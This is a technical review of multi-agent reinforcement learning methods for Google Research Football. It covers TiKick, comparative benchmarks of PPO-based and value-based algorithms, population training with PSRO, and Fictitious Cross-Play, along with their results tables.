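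All ten players have the same advantage weight at a given step, so the method does not identify which player deserved the credit. Identifying that player is less necessary because the recordings already show a good action for the player near the ball.

The researchers ran 500 matches per method against the built-in AI. They also tested conservative Q-learning (CQL), a value-based method that learns from recorded data and deliberately keeps its value estimates low.

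| Method | Won (%) | Drawn (%) | Lost (%) | Goal difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 0.0 | 25.8 | 74.2 | −1.50 |
| Behaviour cloning | 83.4 | 11.2 | 5.4 | 2.14 |
| + action weights | 89.0 | 8.8 | 2.2 | 2.73 |
| + penalty on "built-in" | 92.6 | 6.4 | 1.0 | 3.06 |
| + discarding poor trajectories | 93.0 | 5.8 | 1.2 | 2.82 |
| + advantage weights (TiKick) | 94.4 | 3.6 | 2.0 | 3.10 |

Plain cloning accounted for most of the final win rate. The first two changes raised it by about nine points, which is probably a real gain. The last two added 1.8 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance with 500 matches per method.

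Huang and colleagues then started MAPPO from the trained network on five Football Academy drills, after dropping the "built-in" action and replacing the network's last layer. The pretrained version learned faster and finished better than MAPPO from scratch, QMIX, MADDPG and CDS on all five drills. On four of them it reached its highest score within a million steps. This is the best evidence that TiKick had learned something about football beyond when to choose the built-in action. The million steps exclude the 66 million steps of recordings and all of WeKick's own training, though, so the comparison doesn't show that the whole process needs less experience. Huang and colleagues left fine-tuning the full-match policy by reinforcement learning to future work.

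### The objection to the "built-in" action

In their empirical study, Song and colleagues object that TiKick's results rest largely on expert demonstrations and on the extra action. The script usually makes a sensible choice, so a player that calls the script explores well without having learned anything. In one of their experiments, adding the action greatly sped up early training. They also got much better results with MAPPO than the poor ones Huang and colleagues reported.

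The objection is strong for full matches. If TiKick copied its data perfectly, one player would act and nine would follow the script at every step, as they already did in WeKick. The network would only have learned to recognise which player should act. In Huang and colleagues' own results, plain cloning mostly chose "built-in" and still won 83.4% of its matches, which raises the same doubt. They don't report testing a team whose players always choose "built-in", which would show how much of the win rate comes from the script.

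But TiKick was not just a copy of WeKick. Lin and colleagues compared both systems with TiZero, which beat them by a wide margin, and with several other opponents. The table gives per-match averages for TiKick, WeKick and the built-in AI on its hard setting.

| System | Won (%) | Goals | Passes | Assists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeKick | 26.8 | 0.88 | 5.3 | 0.20 |
| TiKick | 54.3 | 1.79 | 7.0 | 0.61 |
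| Built-in AI, hard | 15.6 | 0.52 | 11.5 | 0.20 |

In Lin and colleagues' results, TiKick won twice as often as the agent it learned from, although they argue that learning from demonstrations limits an agent to the skill of the demonstrators. Copying only one-sided wins and letting several players act at once may each have helped, but no experiment separates these explanations. TiKick was still far from unbeatable, and a later method, Fictitious Cross-Play, beat it.

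### What one-player matches isolate

IMPALA beat the hard opponent in full matches with more players than the five-a-side matches in which QMIX won nothing. Both kinds of match had random shots and lasted 3,000 steps. The simulator's physics and the length of a match therefore can't be enough to make multi-agent methods fail.

They still make learning slow. Even with a single learned player, PPO lost to the medium and hard opponents after 50 million steps, and IMPALA needed 500 million steps and a shaped reward to beat the hard one. When a multi-agent method fails after about as many steps, the number of learning agents may not be the reason. A one-player run with the same algorithm, input and reward would help show whether it is.

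A learner may also beat the built-in AI by exploiting a flaw in its script. Song and colleagues' ten-player teams learned to rush into the opponent's half because the hard bot sometimes fails to detect that its own players are offside. They then took the free kick and dribbled through to shoot. A learner that controls one player cannot send its teammates upfield like this, but it may find other weaknesses in the same bot.

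Controlling only one player removes several difficulties at once, so success in this setting cannot show which of them makes learning fail with larger teams. The learner faces fewer joint actions, and its teammates follow a fixed script instead of changing as they learn. The script also puts them in useful positions from the first match, when learned players would still be moving at random.

Controlling one player also makes credit assignment easier. When that player passes, the learner takes over the receiver, so the pass and the shot that follows are part of the same stream of experience. Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues had to make their attackers share experience to get a similar effect in Half Field Offense.

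To separate these causes, researchers would have to run the full match with one, three and ten learned players, using the same algorithm, reward and number of steps each time. Kurach and colleagues varied the number of players only in a drill, where all three versions had enough time to learn.

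## The same seven algorithms from three players to eleven

A learner that controls one player at a time never has to coordinate with other learners. Song and colleagues compared seven methods with every outfield player under learned control. They tested them on six Academy drills, five-a-side matches and eleven-a-side matches, always against the built-in AI. Every method trained for the same number of steps on a given task: 10 million for three against one and for pass and shoot, 20 million for run, pass and shoot, 30 million for the corner and the two counter-attacks, and 100 million for each kind of match.

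The table shows the percentage of attacks or matches each method won, averaged over five training runs (three at eleven-a-side) and taken at the best point of training.

| Task | Learning players | IPPO | MAPPO | HAPPO | A2PO | MAT | QMIX | QPLEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass and shoot | 2 | 93.7 | 92.9 | 94.0 | 93.2 | 96.6 | 95.6 | 88.1 |
| Run, pass and shoot | 2 | 73.7 | 66.0 | 70.4 | 79.9 | 81.1 | 58.1 | 68.8 |
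| Three against one | 3 | 91.7 | 90.0 | 91.4 | 87.6 | 88.5 | 86.9 | 81.9 |
| Corner | 10 | 50.4 | 50.5 | 47.9 | 59.7 | 71.0 | 20.0 | 28.8 |
| Counter-attack, easy | 10 | 85.7 | 88.9 | 78.0 | 80.9 | 89.3 | 57.5 | 43.3 |
| Counter-attack, hard | 10 | 71.6 | 81.3 | 75.2 | 80.7 | 87.0 | 56.3 | 33.8 |
| Five-a-side match | 4 | 99.1 | 96.0 | 98.0 | 95.0 | 99.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Eleven-a-side match | 10 | 52.7 | 45.4 | 52.1 | 50.1 | 59.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

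The first five methods are policy-gradient methods built on PPO, and the last two are value-based. QMIX nearly matches the PPO methods in three against one, but its win rate falls to 20.0% in the corner drill and it never wins a full match. The PPO methods win almost every five-a-side match, but only 45.4% to 59.7% of eleven-a-side matches.

The number of learning players alone does not explain the order of difficulty. The corner and the counter-attacks all have ten learners, yet every method did worse in the corner. Song and colleagues point out that a corner crowds all the players together, so the policy has to organise the whole team, whereas in a counter-attack most of the team is far from the ball.

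Song and colleagues also added CDS's exploration bonus to QMIX and QPLEX. Plain QMIX does far worse on the drills. Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, tuned it themselves and reached only 8.1% in three against one after 25 million steps, compared with 76.6% for CDS and 88.0% for MAPPO. The bonus therefore probably accounts for much of the 86.9% in the table, which would also help to explain why QMIX's results on this drill vary so much between studies.

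### How HAPPO, A2PO and MAT differ from MAPPO

IPPO (independent PPO) gives each player a critic that receives only that player's observations, while MAPPO's critic receives the state of the whole game. The two methods otherwise work alike, and both update all the players at once from the same batch of matches.

Simultaneous updates can conflict. Suppose two midfielders usually hold their positions when a ball runs loose between them, but in the batch each did well the few times he went for it alone. Both updates make going for the ball more likely, so in the next match both players may leave the midfield.

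**HAPPO** updates the players one after another and takes the earlier updates into account. If the first midfielder's update halves his probability of staying back, the examples in which he stayed back count half as much in the second midfielder's update. The second midfielder therefore learns less from the times when going for the ball worked because the first stayed back. In theory, such updates never make the team's joint policy worse.

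**A2PO** also updates players in sequence, in an order chosen partly by a greedy rule. Before each player's turn, it corrects the advantage estimates to account for the updates already made to teammates.

Updating players in sequence brought little benefit in these results. A2PO did better than MAPPO on four of the eight tasks and worse on the other four, and IPPO, which updates everyone at once, beat both A2PO and HAPPO in full matches. One possible reason is that the players shared a network in the matches, so an update from one player's data also changed the other players' policies. At eleven-a-side, Song and colleagues also divided the ten players into five blocks, updating about two players at a time.

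A2PO looked better in its own paper, *Order Matters* (2023), which reports full matches in which A2PO's players passed to teammates in ways that led to goals. The paper attributes this to the correction for preceding updates, but the passing may also depend on the reward. *Order Matters* used a dense, hand-designed reward, while Song and colleagues used only the simulator's scoring and checkpoint rewards.

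**MAT** (multi-agent transformer) treats a team's decision as a sequence, as a language model treats a sentence. A transformer network reads every player's observation and chooses the players' actions one at a time, each depending on the ones before it. The same idea let Fu and colleagues' sequential policies use every good outcome of the XOR game. MAT had the highest win rate on seven of the eight tasks, and its lead was largest in the crowded corner drill.

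However, MAT controls the whole team with a single controller, so its players cannot act separately after training. Song and colleagues credit both this centralised control and the transformer's ability to relate the players' inputs to each other, but the comparison does not separate their effects. At eleven-a-side, MAT beat IPPO by only seven percentage points, so most of the difficulty remained even when one controller coordinated all ten players' choices.

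### Two improvements that brought no clear gain

QPLEX can represent Son and colleagues' payoff table, on which QMIX fails, but in football it did worse than QMIX on four of the six drills and also won no matches. This suggests that QMIX failed in football for a different reason.

The drill results are too noisy to show that QPLEX is worse than QMIX. In the hard counter-attack, QPLEX trailed QMIX by 22.5 points, but the standard deviation between runs was 25.6 points for QPLEX and 18.2 for QMIX. With five runs each, the gap is about 1.6 standard errors, which could be due to chance. The results do make it unlikely that monotonic mixing was the main obstacle. If it were, QPLEX, which doesn't have that restriction, should have shown some improvement in the matches.

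MAPPO's centralised critic did not clearly help either. MAPPO did better than IPPO on both counter-attacks, about as well in the corner, and worse on the other five tasks, including both kinds of match. At eleven-a-side, IPPO led by 7.3 points, with standard deviations below three points.

A centralised critic is useful when it has information that the players lack, but in this simulator every player already observes the whole pitch. For this reason, Yu and colleagues consider MAPPO and IPPO indistinguishable on the drills and report them under one name. Their results in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players cannot see their own cards, support this explanation. With two players, MAPPO and IPPO had similar average scores (23.89 and 24.00), but with five players MAPPO scored 23.04 and IPPO 20.75. So a centralised critic can matter more in larger teams, but probably only where the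 players lack information.

### Rewards, inputs and shared networks

Song and colleagues also tested three choices that do not depend on the algorithm. They averaged these results over the five PPO methods and left out QMIX and QPLEX.

The dense reward gave better and more stable results than goals alone on all six drills. It mattered even more at five-a-side, where the PPO methods could not easily learn to win from goals alone. Their teams instead learned to keep the ball without moving forward or attacking. Song and colleagues think the teams scored too few goals early in training and conceded too many, which made them cautious.

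At eleven-a-side, learning from goals alone was less of a problem. Song and colleagues suggest that a team with more learning players is more likely to score by chance. If so, adding players makes coordination harder but exploration easier, even though there are more joint actions to explore.

Their earlier study of IPPO at eleven-a-side shows in more detail how caution develops. The researchers ended the learning sequence each time a team scored. With a discount factor of 1, a position's value is then roughly the chance that the learner's team scores next minus the chance that the opponent does. IPPO learned reliably with this setup. With a discount factor of 0.995 or 0.99, the value estimates swung widely and became more pessimistic as training went on, and some runs never learned to win.

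When the researchers reduced the penalty for conceding a goal in one of the failed runs with 0.995, the agents learned to beat the bot, and learned fastest with a penalty of 0.2 instead of 1. One explanation is that an untrained team concedes far more than it scores, so a large penalty makes every position look bad. Another is that a low penalty encourages reckless attacking, which works well against this bot. The later comparison still used 0.995 for matches, so its eleven-a-side win rates may understate what the same methods can do.

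Hand-made inputs, such as relative positions, also made learning faster, but more information did not always help. In the earlier study, agents learned more slowly from a set of 312 numbers, which included details about offside and the state of the match, than from the set of 217. In the corner and counter-attack drills, MAT did equally well with the simple and the hand-made inputs, perhaps because a transformer can work out such relations itself.

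Separate networks did slightly better than a shared one in some small drills but worse in the counter-attacks, and they took much longer to train. Song and colleagues therefore used a shared network for the matches. Their results give no sign that parameter sharing held the teams back.

### What the training cost, and how each study counts steps

On 128 processor cores, a three-against-one run took 26 to 52 minutes with one graphics card. With four cards, a five-a-side run took four to six hours and an eleven-a-side run took eight to seventeen. The eleven-a-side runs took 3.3 to 6.2 hours in a variant that played matches and updated the networks at the same time and let the learner reuse some data. The simulator accounts for 73% of the time spent playing matches, so a faster learning algorithm would save little of that time unless it needed fewer matches.

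The experiments used about 130,000 processor-hours in total, or six weeks on one 128-core machine, excluding tuning. QMIX and QPLEX often took two to four days per run with their original code.

These step counts seem to conflict with the abstract of the earlier study, in which IPPO beats the hardest bot from scratch "within 2 million steps". The 2024 journal version keeps that figure. In the later comparison, IPPO trained for 100 million steps and won only 52.7% of its matches.

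The two studies almost certainly count different things. Two million simulator steps would amount to only 667 matches, which does not fit the earlier study's own training times. In each round of training, every worker (one copy of the game) plays a 3,000-step match, and a round takes about 70 seconds. With 100 workers and the larger of two batch sizes, IPPO won 60% of its matches after 9.7 hours and 80% after 15.7 hours. This gives the following counts:

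| Win rate | Rounds | Steps per worker | Steps across all 100 workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | about 500 | 1.5 million | 150 million |
| 80% | about 810 | 2.4 million | 240 million |

Song and colleagues don't define a step in the earlier study, but two million falls between the two figures for a single worker, so they most likely counted the steps in only one copy of the game, not the other 99.

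The later comparison evidently counts simulator steps across all copies of the simulator. At eleven-a-side, each round collected 60 matches, or 180,000 steps, so 100 million steps took about 556 rounds. A match takes at least 42 seconds on one processor thread, so these rounds took at least about 6.5 hours, which is consistent with total training times of eight to seventeen hours. If each of the ten players' steps had been counted separately, the minimum would have been only about 40 minutes.

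Under this reading, the two studies agree fairly well. In the earlier one, 100 million steps with 100 workers correspond to about 6.5 hours, and IPPO reached a 40% win rate after 6.1 hours. In the later one, IPPO reached 52.7% with the same number of steps but a different reward and discount factor. The earlier study's 80% probably reflects longer training rather than a far more efficient method.

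### Why QMIX and QPLEX never won a match

QMIX did better in counter-attacks with ten learning players than in five-a-side matches with four. This weakens Song and colleagues' suspicion that value-based methods struggle because there are so many states and joint actions. Two experiments in other studies weaken it further.

In Kurach and colleagues' matches with one controlled player, the policy-gradient method IMPALA beat the hard bot, while the value-based method Ape-X DQN lost to it after the same amount of training. Value-based learning can therefore lag behind in full matches even without joint actions. Ape-X DQN still came close to matching the bot, so having several learners may make the problem worse.

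The other experiment got QMIX to work in matches. *Containerized Distributed Value-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reported the first solution of the five-a-side game, using QMIX as the underlying algorithm. Its system, CMARL, splits training across three containers, each with 13 copies of the game, its own learner and its own store of past play. The containers send a share of their experience to a central learner, which trains the final QMIX network.

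CMARL changes two things besides the amount of play. It samples past matches with higher total reward more often. If the total can range from −5 to +5, a match with +3 has a priority of 0.8 and one with −3 has a priority of 0.2, so the learner samples the first four times as often. CMARL also rewards each container for choosing actions with different probabilities from the average container, so that the containers behave differently and the central learner receives more varied play.

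CMARL was the only method in Wu and colleagues' tests with a positive goal difference on their three football tasks, and the comparison included an ordinary parallel QMIX with the same 39 copies of the game. A positive goal difference is a much weaker result than the PPO methods' 95% win rates, but it shows that neither the number of joint actions at five-a-side nor monotonic mixing makes the match impossible for QMIX.

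There are several other possible reasons for the zero win rates.

QMIX and QPLEX may have failed because they trained for too few steps. They had the same 100 million steps as the PPO methods, and Song and colleagues conclude only that the two fail within a reasonable number of steps. More training might help, as it did for IMPALA. However, Wu and colleagues' tests of a parallel QMIX show that running more copies of the game at once is not always enough.

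Song and colleagues tuned the PPO methods carefully, with separate settings for drills and matches, but took the settings for QMIX and QPLEX from the CDS study. jidiai's *GRF MARL*, the code release for the comparison, contains the five PPO methods in one framework and links to a separate project for the other two, so the two sets of methods differ in code as well as in algorithm.

Tuning probably explains only part of the gap. Yu and colleagues tried as many settings for QMIX as for MAPPO, and plain QMIX still won no more than 16.1% of the time on any of six drills. Wu and colleagues tuned CMARL only on the easy counter-attack and used the same settings at five-a-side, so it succeeded there without being tuned for matches.

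The PPO methods collect a batch of matches, train on it several times (20 times for IPPO and MAPPO at five-a-side) and discard it. QMIX and QPLEX keep learning from stored matches that earlier versions of the team played. In those matches, a through ball may have failed because the striker had not yet learned to run behind the defence. The stored result then makes the pass look bad even after the striker has improved.

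Fu and colleagues note that Q-learning tends to do better in practice when its data come from a policy close to the current one, and their XOR results fit this. But their factorised methods failed on the longer Bridge game even with such data. CMARL also learns from stored matches, so old data don't necessarily make learning fail if the learner chooses well among them.

The PPO methods' cautious play at five-a-side shows that even good algorithms can fail there when they are rewarded only for goals. The checkpoint reward fixed this for PPO but not for QMIX and QPLEX, so sparse reward cannot be the whole explanation. But a learner that samples its stored matches regardless of how they went will mostly see failed attacks early on, a problem CMARL addresses through the way it chooses matches.

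Of these explanations, the combination of rare success and learning from mostly unsuccessful old matches fits the evidence best. It explains the collapse at five-a-side, where there are fewer joint actions than in the counter-attacks, and the success of CMARL, a version of QMIX that replays its best matches more often. The evidence isn't conclusive, because CMARL also changed the amount of play and the exploration.

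A direct test would add these changes one at a time to Song and colleagues' QMIX in five-a-side football. Newer value-based methods have not resolved the question. *Episodic Memory Temporal Consistency for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* also makes more use of good attacks, but its football experiments cover only three short drills.

### What the winning teams learned

In both kinds of match, all five PPO methods converged on the same solo dribble and offside trap, and so depended on a weakness in the hard bot's script.

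This makes the win rates harder to interpret, because a method that wins 99% of its five-a-side matches may be good at football or just good at finding this weakness. IPPO, MAPPO, HAPPO and A2PO may also get similar results because exploiting the weakness doesn't require the coordination that the more elaborate methods provide. Passing plays a much smaller part than in the drills, where teams often learned to move the ball to a wide player before shooting.

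*M3HF* (2025) tries to improve teamwork by changing the reward. People watch the team and give feedback between phases of training, such as that players should run into space. The method won more five-a-side matches against the hard bot than IPPO and MAPPO, and its players moved more and had more good shots. IPPO and MAPPO won 99.1% and 96.0% of matches in Song and colleagues' tests, so the baselines in *M3HF* presumably had less training or different settings. The result is therefore better evidence that the method speeds up learning than that it raises the highest win rate a team can reach.

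### Training against a population of opponents

To make teams less dependent on one opponent's weaknesses, Song and colleagues released a framework that trains them against a growing population of policies. Its main algorithm is PSRO (policy-space response oracles), which repeats four steps:

1. Every policy in the population plays every other, and a table records the average goal differences.
2. The algorithm treats this table as a matrix game, in which choosing a policy is a single move, and computes a Nash equilibrium. This is a mixture of policies that no single policy in the population can beat on average.
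3. A new team trains against opponents drawn from that mixture, which makes it an approximate best response.
4. The new team joins the population.

If three policies beat each other in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, the mixture contains a third of each. The new team then has to play well against all three, whereas in plain self-play it would face only the latest one.

In a five-a-side trial, the population began with only the built-in AI. The first new team beat the built-in AI. The second beat the first but lost to the built-in AI, as Kurach and colleagues' agent B had done with one controlled player. By the eleventh generation, the newest team beat every policy in the population. This is an improvement over beating only the latest opponent, but it is little evidence of how the team would do against opponents outside the population.

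The same approach went wrong at eleven-a-side in the earlier study. Each new team started from the previous team's network, which saves time but also passes on its style of play. The first team had learned to charge forward against the scripted bot, and later teams kept charging, with only small changes such as more accurate shooting. In replays, both teams stood in each other's penalty area and hardly defended.

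One generation learned to keep two defenders back, but it lost to the bot. The next generation had the bot among its training opponents, gave up defending and beat it again. Song and colleagues call this style of play without defending a local minimum. Any small step towards ordinary defending loses matches against the bot, so learning reverses it. They got more varied teams by leaving the bot out of the population.

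They also gave separate populations different rewards. They subtracted a tenth of the player's distance to the ball from one team's reward, which taught the team to press as a group. Rewards for complex skills were harder to design. A reward for passing led to many pointless passes, and a penalty for losing the ball discouraged players from passing at all.

Training against a pressing opponent worked better. The team learned to pass well with rewards for goals only, presumably because a player who kept the ball under pressure soon lost it. The scripted bot rarely forces players to pass, so the lack of passing in the main comparison may be due to the opponent as much as the algorithms.

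In the final stage, called league training, one main team keeps training against the whole population, playing more matches against opponents it struggles to beat. At the same time, an "exploiter" trains only against the newest version of the main team, much like Littman's challenger in grid soccer. The exploiter then joins the population, so the main team has to fix the weakness the exploiter found. Late in this process, each generation took one to two days to reach an 80% win rate.

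The resulting teams were stronger in both attack and defence. But Song and colleagues chose by hand which policies to continue with, and sometimes tuned a team to remove bad habits. They acknowledge that other researchers may not be able to reproduce the whole procedure, and released the trained teams instead.

Even league training did not stop one of the released five-a-side teams from learning to score easily by distracting the opposing goalkeeper. The built-in AI controls the goalkeeper on every team, so every opponent in the population had the same flaw, and training against more of them could not correct it.

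Testing against new opponents is a better check on such habits. Song and colleagues set up a public ranking in which submitted teams play each other, and users had entered 486 eleven-a-side agents by the time of the paper. *Computing Ex Ante Equilibrium in Heterogeneous Zero-Sum Team Games* (2024) uses a similar check at five-a-side, on the grounds that exploitability can't even be estimated in a game this complex.

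The paper's method, H-PSRO, did better against a set of unseen opponents than Team PSRO, an earlier form of PSRO for teams. The paper attributes Team PSRO's weaker play to team policies that cannot express enough different roles. A population can supply varied opponents, but a team training against them still needs a policy flexible enough to respond.

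## Fictitious Cross-Play from matrix games to football

The players on a team that trains against a population of opponents still have to find good responses together. *Fictitious Cross-Play* (Xu, Liang and colleagues, 2023) studies how teams fail at this, proposes a remedy, and tests it in matrix games, a grid game and eleven-a-side football.

### Team rock-paper-scissors

In their simplest game, two teams of two play rock-paper-scissors. Each player chooses 0 or 1, and the pair of choices decides the team's move. The paper's written rule is that two 0s make rock, two 1s make paper and a mixture makes scissors. The analysis that follows it only works if two 1s make scissors and a mixture makes paper, which gives this table:

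| Team's choices | Move | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| One of each | Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Both 1 | Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose both teams play scissors. If one player switches to 0, the team plays paper and loses. If both teammates switch, the team plays rock and wins. No player gains by changing alone, so this is a local Nash equilibrium. In a global Nash equilibrium, no team could do better even if all its players changed together. Every global equilibrium is also a local one, but not the other way round. (The written rule gives a game with the same structure, except that the trap is rock.)

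Team exploitability measures how far a pair of teams is from a global equilibrium, where it is 0. It is the sum of the payoffs that the best joint response to each team would earn. When both teams play scissors, rock earns 1 against each of them, so the exploitability is 2.

Whether a player learns to choose 0 against scissors depends on how often the teammate chooses 0. If the teammate does so with probability p, the player earns 2p − 1 on average by choosing 0 and −p by choosing 1, so choosing 0 is better only when p is above 1/3.

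In self-play the opponents change too, so even this route fails. If all four players choose 0 with the same probability q, a player who switches from 1 to 0 changes the team's expected payoff by 3q(1 − q) − 1. This is at most −0.25, so all four players drift towards 1 from any shared starting point, and both teams end up playing scissors.

At the global equilibrium, each team plays rock, paper and scissors a third of the time. Two players who randomise separately cannot do this, because their probabilities of choosing 0 would have to add up to 1 and multiply to 1/3, but two numbers that add up to 1 multiply to at most 1/4. The teammates have to settle on a move together before the game, for example by drawing one of several stored team policies at random. *Team-PSRO for Learning Approximate TMECor in Large Team Games*, by McAleer, Farina and colleagues, studies equilibria of this kind, in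 which teammates can agree on a plan beforehand but cannot communicate during play.

### Why larger teams are more likely to get stuck

Xu and colleagues prove that the trap can become harder to avoid as teams grow. Their proof uses a game between two teams of N players, each of whom chooses 0 or 1. Normally the team with more 1s wins by the difference, but a team whose players all choose 0 beats every other team. It wins by C, which is much smaller than N, if all its opponents choose 1, and otherwise by a tiny amount ε for each opponent who chooses 1.

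Suppose N is 10, C is 1.5 and everybody chooses 1. A player who switches to 0 alone turns a draw into a loss by 1, while ten players who switch together win by 1.5. So "all 1s" is a local equilibrium, and "all 0s" is the only global one.

The theorem covers learners that "preserve preferences". If one action has looked at least as good as another at every step so far, such a learner never shifts its probabilities towards the worse one, and a larger advantage never produces a smaller shift. This includes fictitious self-play, in which a learner also trains against its own past versions, and several classical algorithms that provably reach an equilibrium when each side is a single player. None of them converges to the global equilibrium if, at the start, every player i satisfies

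π₋ᵢ(0) ≤ 1 / (N + 1 + 2C + ε)

where π₋ᵢ(0) is the probability that all of player i's teammates choose 0. When this probability is so small, choosing 1 pays at least as well as choosing 0 for every player. Nobody becomes more likely to choose 0, so the probability cannot rise, and the same reasoning applies at the next step.

If ten players each start by choosing 0 half the time, π₋ᵢ(0) is 1/512, far below the limit of about 1/14. With random starting probabilities, the chance of getting stuck is at least 1 − e^(−Ω(N)), so the chance of escaping shrinks exponentially as the team grows. For ten players and C = 1.5, the condition holds for at least 98% of random starts.

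The theorem assumes that players update separately and know the exact expected payoff of each action. It concerns a game built so that all N players must change at once. Football never requires this, so the theorem does not show that self-play must fail in football. It also does not rule out every form of separate learning. *Team-Fictitious Play for Reaching Team-Nash Equilibrium in Multi-team Games* proposes a rule designed to lead self-interested teammates to a team equilibrium. Players respond to their teammates' latest actions and to their beliefs about the other teams, and some inertia slows their changes of action.

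A second theorem in Xu and colleagues' paper shows that any starting policy that leads self-play to the global equilibrium also reaches it against a frozen team of all 0s or all 1s, and that some starting policies reach it only against a frozen team. For example, three players might each start by choosing 0 half the time, with C = 1.5 and ε = 0.1. In self-play, choosing 0 looks worse than choosing 1 by 0.375, so the players drift into the trap. Against a frozen team of all 1s, choosing 0 looks better by 0.125, so they escape it.

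The theorem does not quantify how much a frozen opponent helps, and for large teams it may help very little. Against opponents who all choose 1, choosing 0 is better only if π₋ᵢ(0) is above 1/(N + C). With ten players that threshold is about 1/11.5, but π₋ᵢ(0) is still 1/512, so the players get stuck anyway, each waiting for its teammates to switch.

### PSRO and the need to start from scratch

PSRO, the population-building loop that Song and colleagues used in both match sizes, always trains against frozen opponents. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) introduced it as a generalisation of double oracle, an older algorithm that runs the same loop on matrix games and stops when no new best response improves a player's payoff.

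PSRO can train each best response with reinforcement learning because the environment stops changing once the opponents are frozen. A rule called the meta-solver picks the mixture of opponents. PSRO becomes double oracle if the meta-solver computes a Nash equilibrium, as in Song and colleagues' version, and fictitious play if it weights all stored policies equally. *Policy Space Response Oracles* (2024), a survey, describes the framework as a natural combination of classical equilibrium computation with learning.

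In a team game, each best response is a whole team that trains together. McAleer and colleagues prove that the procedure reaches a team equilibrium if every response is an exact best response. They also explain that this is hard to guarantee because computing an exact best response for a team is intractable in general. In the worst case, the population also has to include every possible joint strategy before the algorithm stops.

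Rock-paper-scissors shows why each new team has to start from scratch. Suppose the stored opponent plays scissors. If the new team starts at random, each player chooses 0 half the time, which is above the threshold of 1/3, so both learn to choose 0 and the team plays rock. If the team instead starts as a copy of the scissors team, its players almost never choose 0, so neither has a reason to try it. When Xu and colleagues ran PSRO without resetting the new policies, it ended at scissors, just as self-play did.

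Training from scratch takes little time in a matrix game, but in football it means every new team has to relearn how to pass and shoot. According to *Competitive Learning*, the documentation for Song and colleagues' GRF-MARL toolkit, best responses are hard to learn from scratch, so the toolkit's version of PSRO reuses earlier weights. This shortcut kept their eleven-a-side teams charging forward.

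The matches between stored policies also take time, because the number of pairs grows from 45 with ten policies to 4,950 with a hundred. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) identifies these matches as the part of the method that uses the most computation.

### How Fictitious Cross-Play works

Fictitious Cross-Play (FXP) trains one main policy without ever resetting it, and uses a second series of policies to find its weaknesses. It starts with two populations, one for past versions of the main policy and one for the "counter" policies, each containing a random policy. It then repeats these steps:

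1. It plays matches between the stored policies and records the results.
2. From these results, it calculates how often each learner should meet each stored opponent.
3. It trains the main policy. By default, the main policy plays itself in 20% of episodes, and a stored policy from either population in the rest.
4. At the same time, it trains a counter policy against stored versions of the main policy only.
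5. It adds a copy of each to its population. The main policy continues from its current weights, while the next counter policy starts from scratch or from an early, half-trained version.

In team rock-paper-scissors, a main policy stuck on scissors trains against a counter policy that has learned rock. Paper beats rock, and a single player can change the team's move from scissors to paper. Once more than a third of the main policy's opponents play rock and the rest play scissors, paper earns a higher average return than scissors, so the main policy switches to it.

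With many stored policies, solving for an exact mixture of opponents takes a lot of computation, so Xu and colleagues use simpler rules for large games. The main policy plays each opponent in proportion to how often it loses to that opponent. A counter policy plays opponents in proportion to its win rate against them multiplied by its loss rate. Ignoring draws, an opponent it beats half the time gets a weight of 0.25, while one it beats 5% of the time gets about 0.05. A new counter policy therefore starts with weak opponents and plays stronger ones as it improves.

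A larger share of self-play, η, makes learning faster but less reliable. The main policy is an ordinary self-play learner when η is 1 and resembles PSRO without resets when η is 0. In one matrix game, values of 1 and 0.8 led quickly to a local equilibrium, while values of 0.6 and below reached the global one, with 0.6 taking the fewest steps.

*A Survey on Self-Play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares FXP with AlphaStar, the StarCraft II program that also trained "exploiter" agents against its main agents. AlphaStar used a single controller for all of a side's units, so it avoided the problem of teammates getting stuck when they fail to change together. FXP uses counter policies mainly to deal with that problem.

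### Results in the small games

In team rock-paper-scissors, Xu and colleagues gave every method 30,000 training steps, including the steps FXP used to train its counter policies. Self-play and fictitious self-play settled on scissors. PSRO with resets circled the global equilibrium and approached it slowly, while FXP reached it quickly. In the game from the theorem, with three players a side, FXP took 85 steps to reach the global equilibrium and PSRO with a Nash meta-solver took 102. The self-play methods had not reached it after 1,000.

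**Seek-attack-defend** has more actions. Each player can collect a reward at a chosen level, attack, or defend. Players who collect have to choose similar levels, or the team earns little. If two opponents attack and nobody on the team defends, the team loses everything it has collected.

Suppose four players each collect 1 point at the top level, for a total of 4. An opposing team with two attackers and two collectors wins 2–0. A team with one defender keeps its 3 points and beats the attacking team 3–2, but loses 4–3 to a team of four collectors. The three plans beat each other in a cycle. Four collectors on each side form a local equilibrium. An attack needs two players, so if only one player stops collecting, the team just loses a point.

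The self-play methods almost always got stuck there. FXP and PSRO with a Nash meta-solver both reached the global equilibrium, a mixture of the three plans. FXP took far fewer steps, likely because its main policy keeps the skill of collecting at the same level, while each new PSRO team has to learn it again. A test of FXP with and without resets gives some support for this explanation, but the paper's text and a figure caption disagree on the result. The text reports 523 steps without resets and 943 with them, and the caption gives the opposite order.

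**MAgent Battle** is a fight between two teams of three on a 15-by-15 grid. Each agent has 10 health points, loses 2 when hit and recovers slowly. A hit earns 0.1 and a kill earns 10, with equal penalties for the other side. Every method used MAPPO and 100 million frames of training. Exploitability could not be computed exactly, so the researchers estimated it by training a challenger against each final policy or population for 20 million frames. The table shows averages over three runs, with the reported spread in brackets. Elo ratings are based on results between the methods, and a 200-point lead corresponds to winning about 76% of the time.

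| Method | Exploitability (lower is better) | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 28.66 (0.80) | 782 |
| Neural replicator dynamics | 26.72 (1.43) | 1143 |
| PSRO, equal weights | 24.63 (3.35) | 1495 |
| PSRO, Nash | 22.54 (1.65) | 1544 |
| Online double oracle | 21.76 (2.19) | 1589 |
| Fictitious self-play | 21.21 (1.87) | 1627 |
| FXP | 10.62 (2.73) | 1832 |

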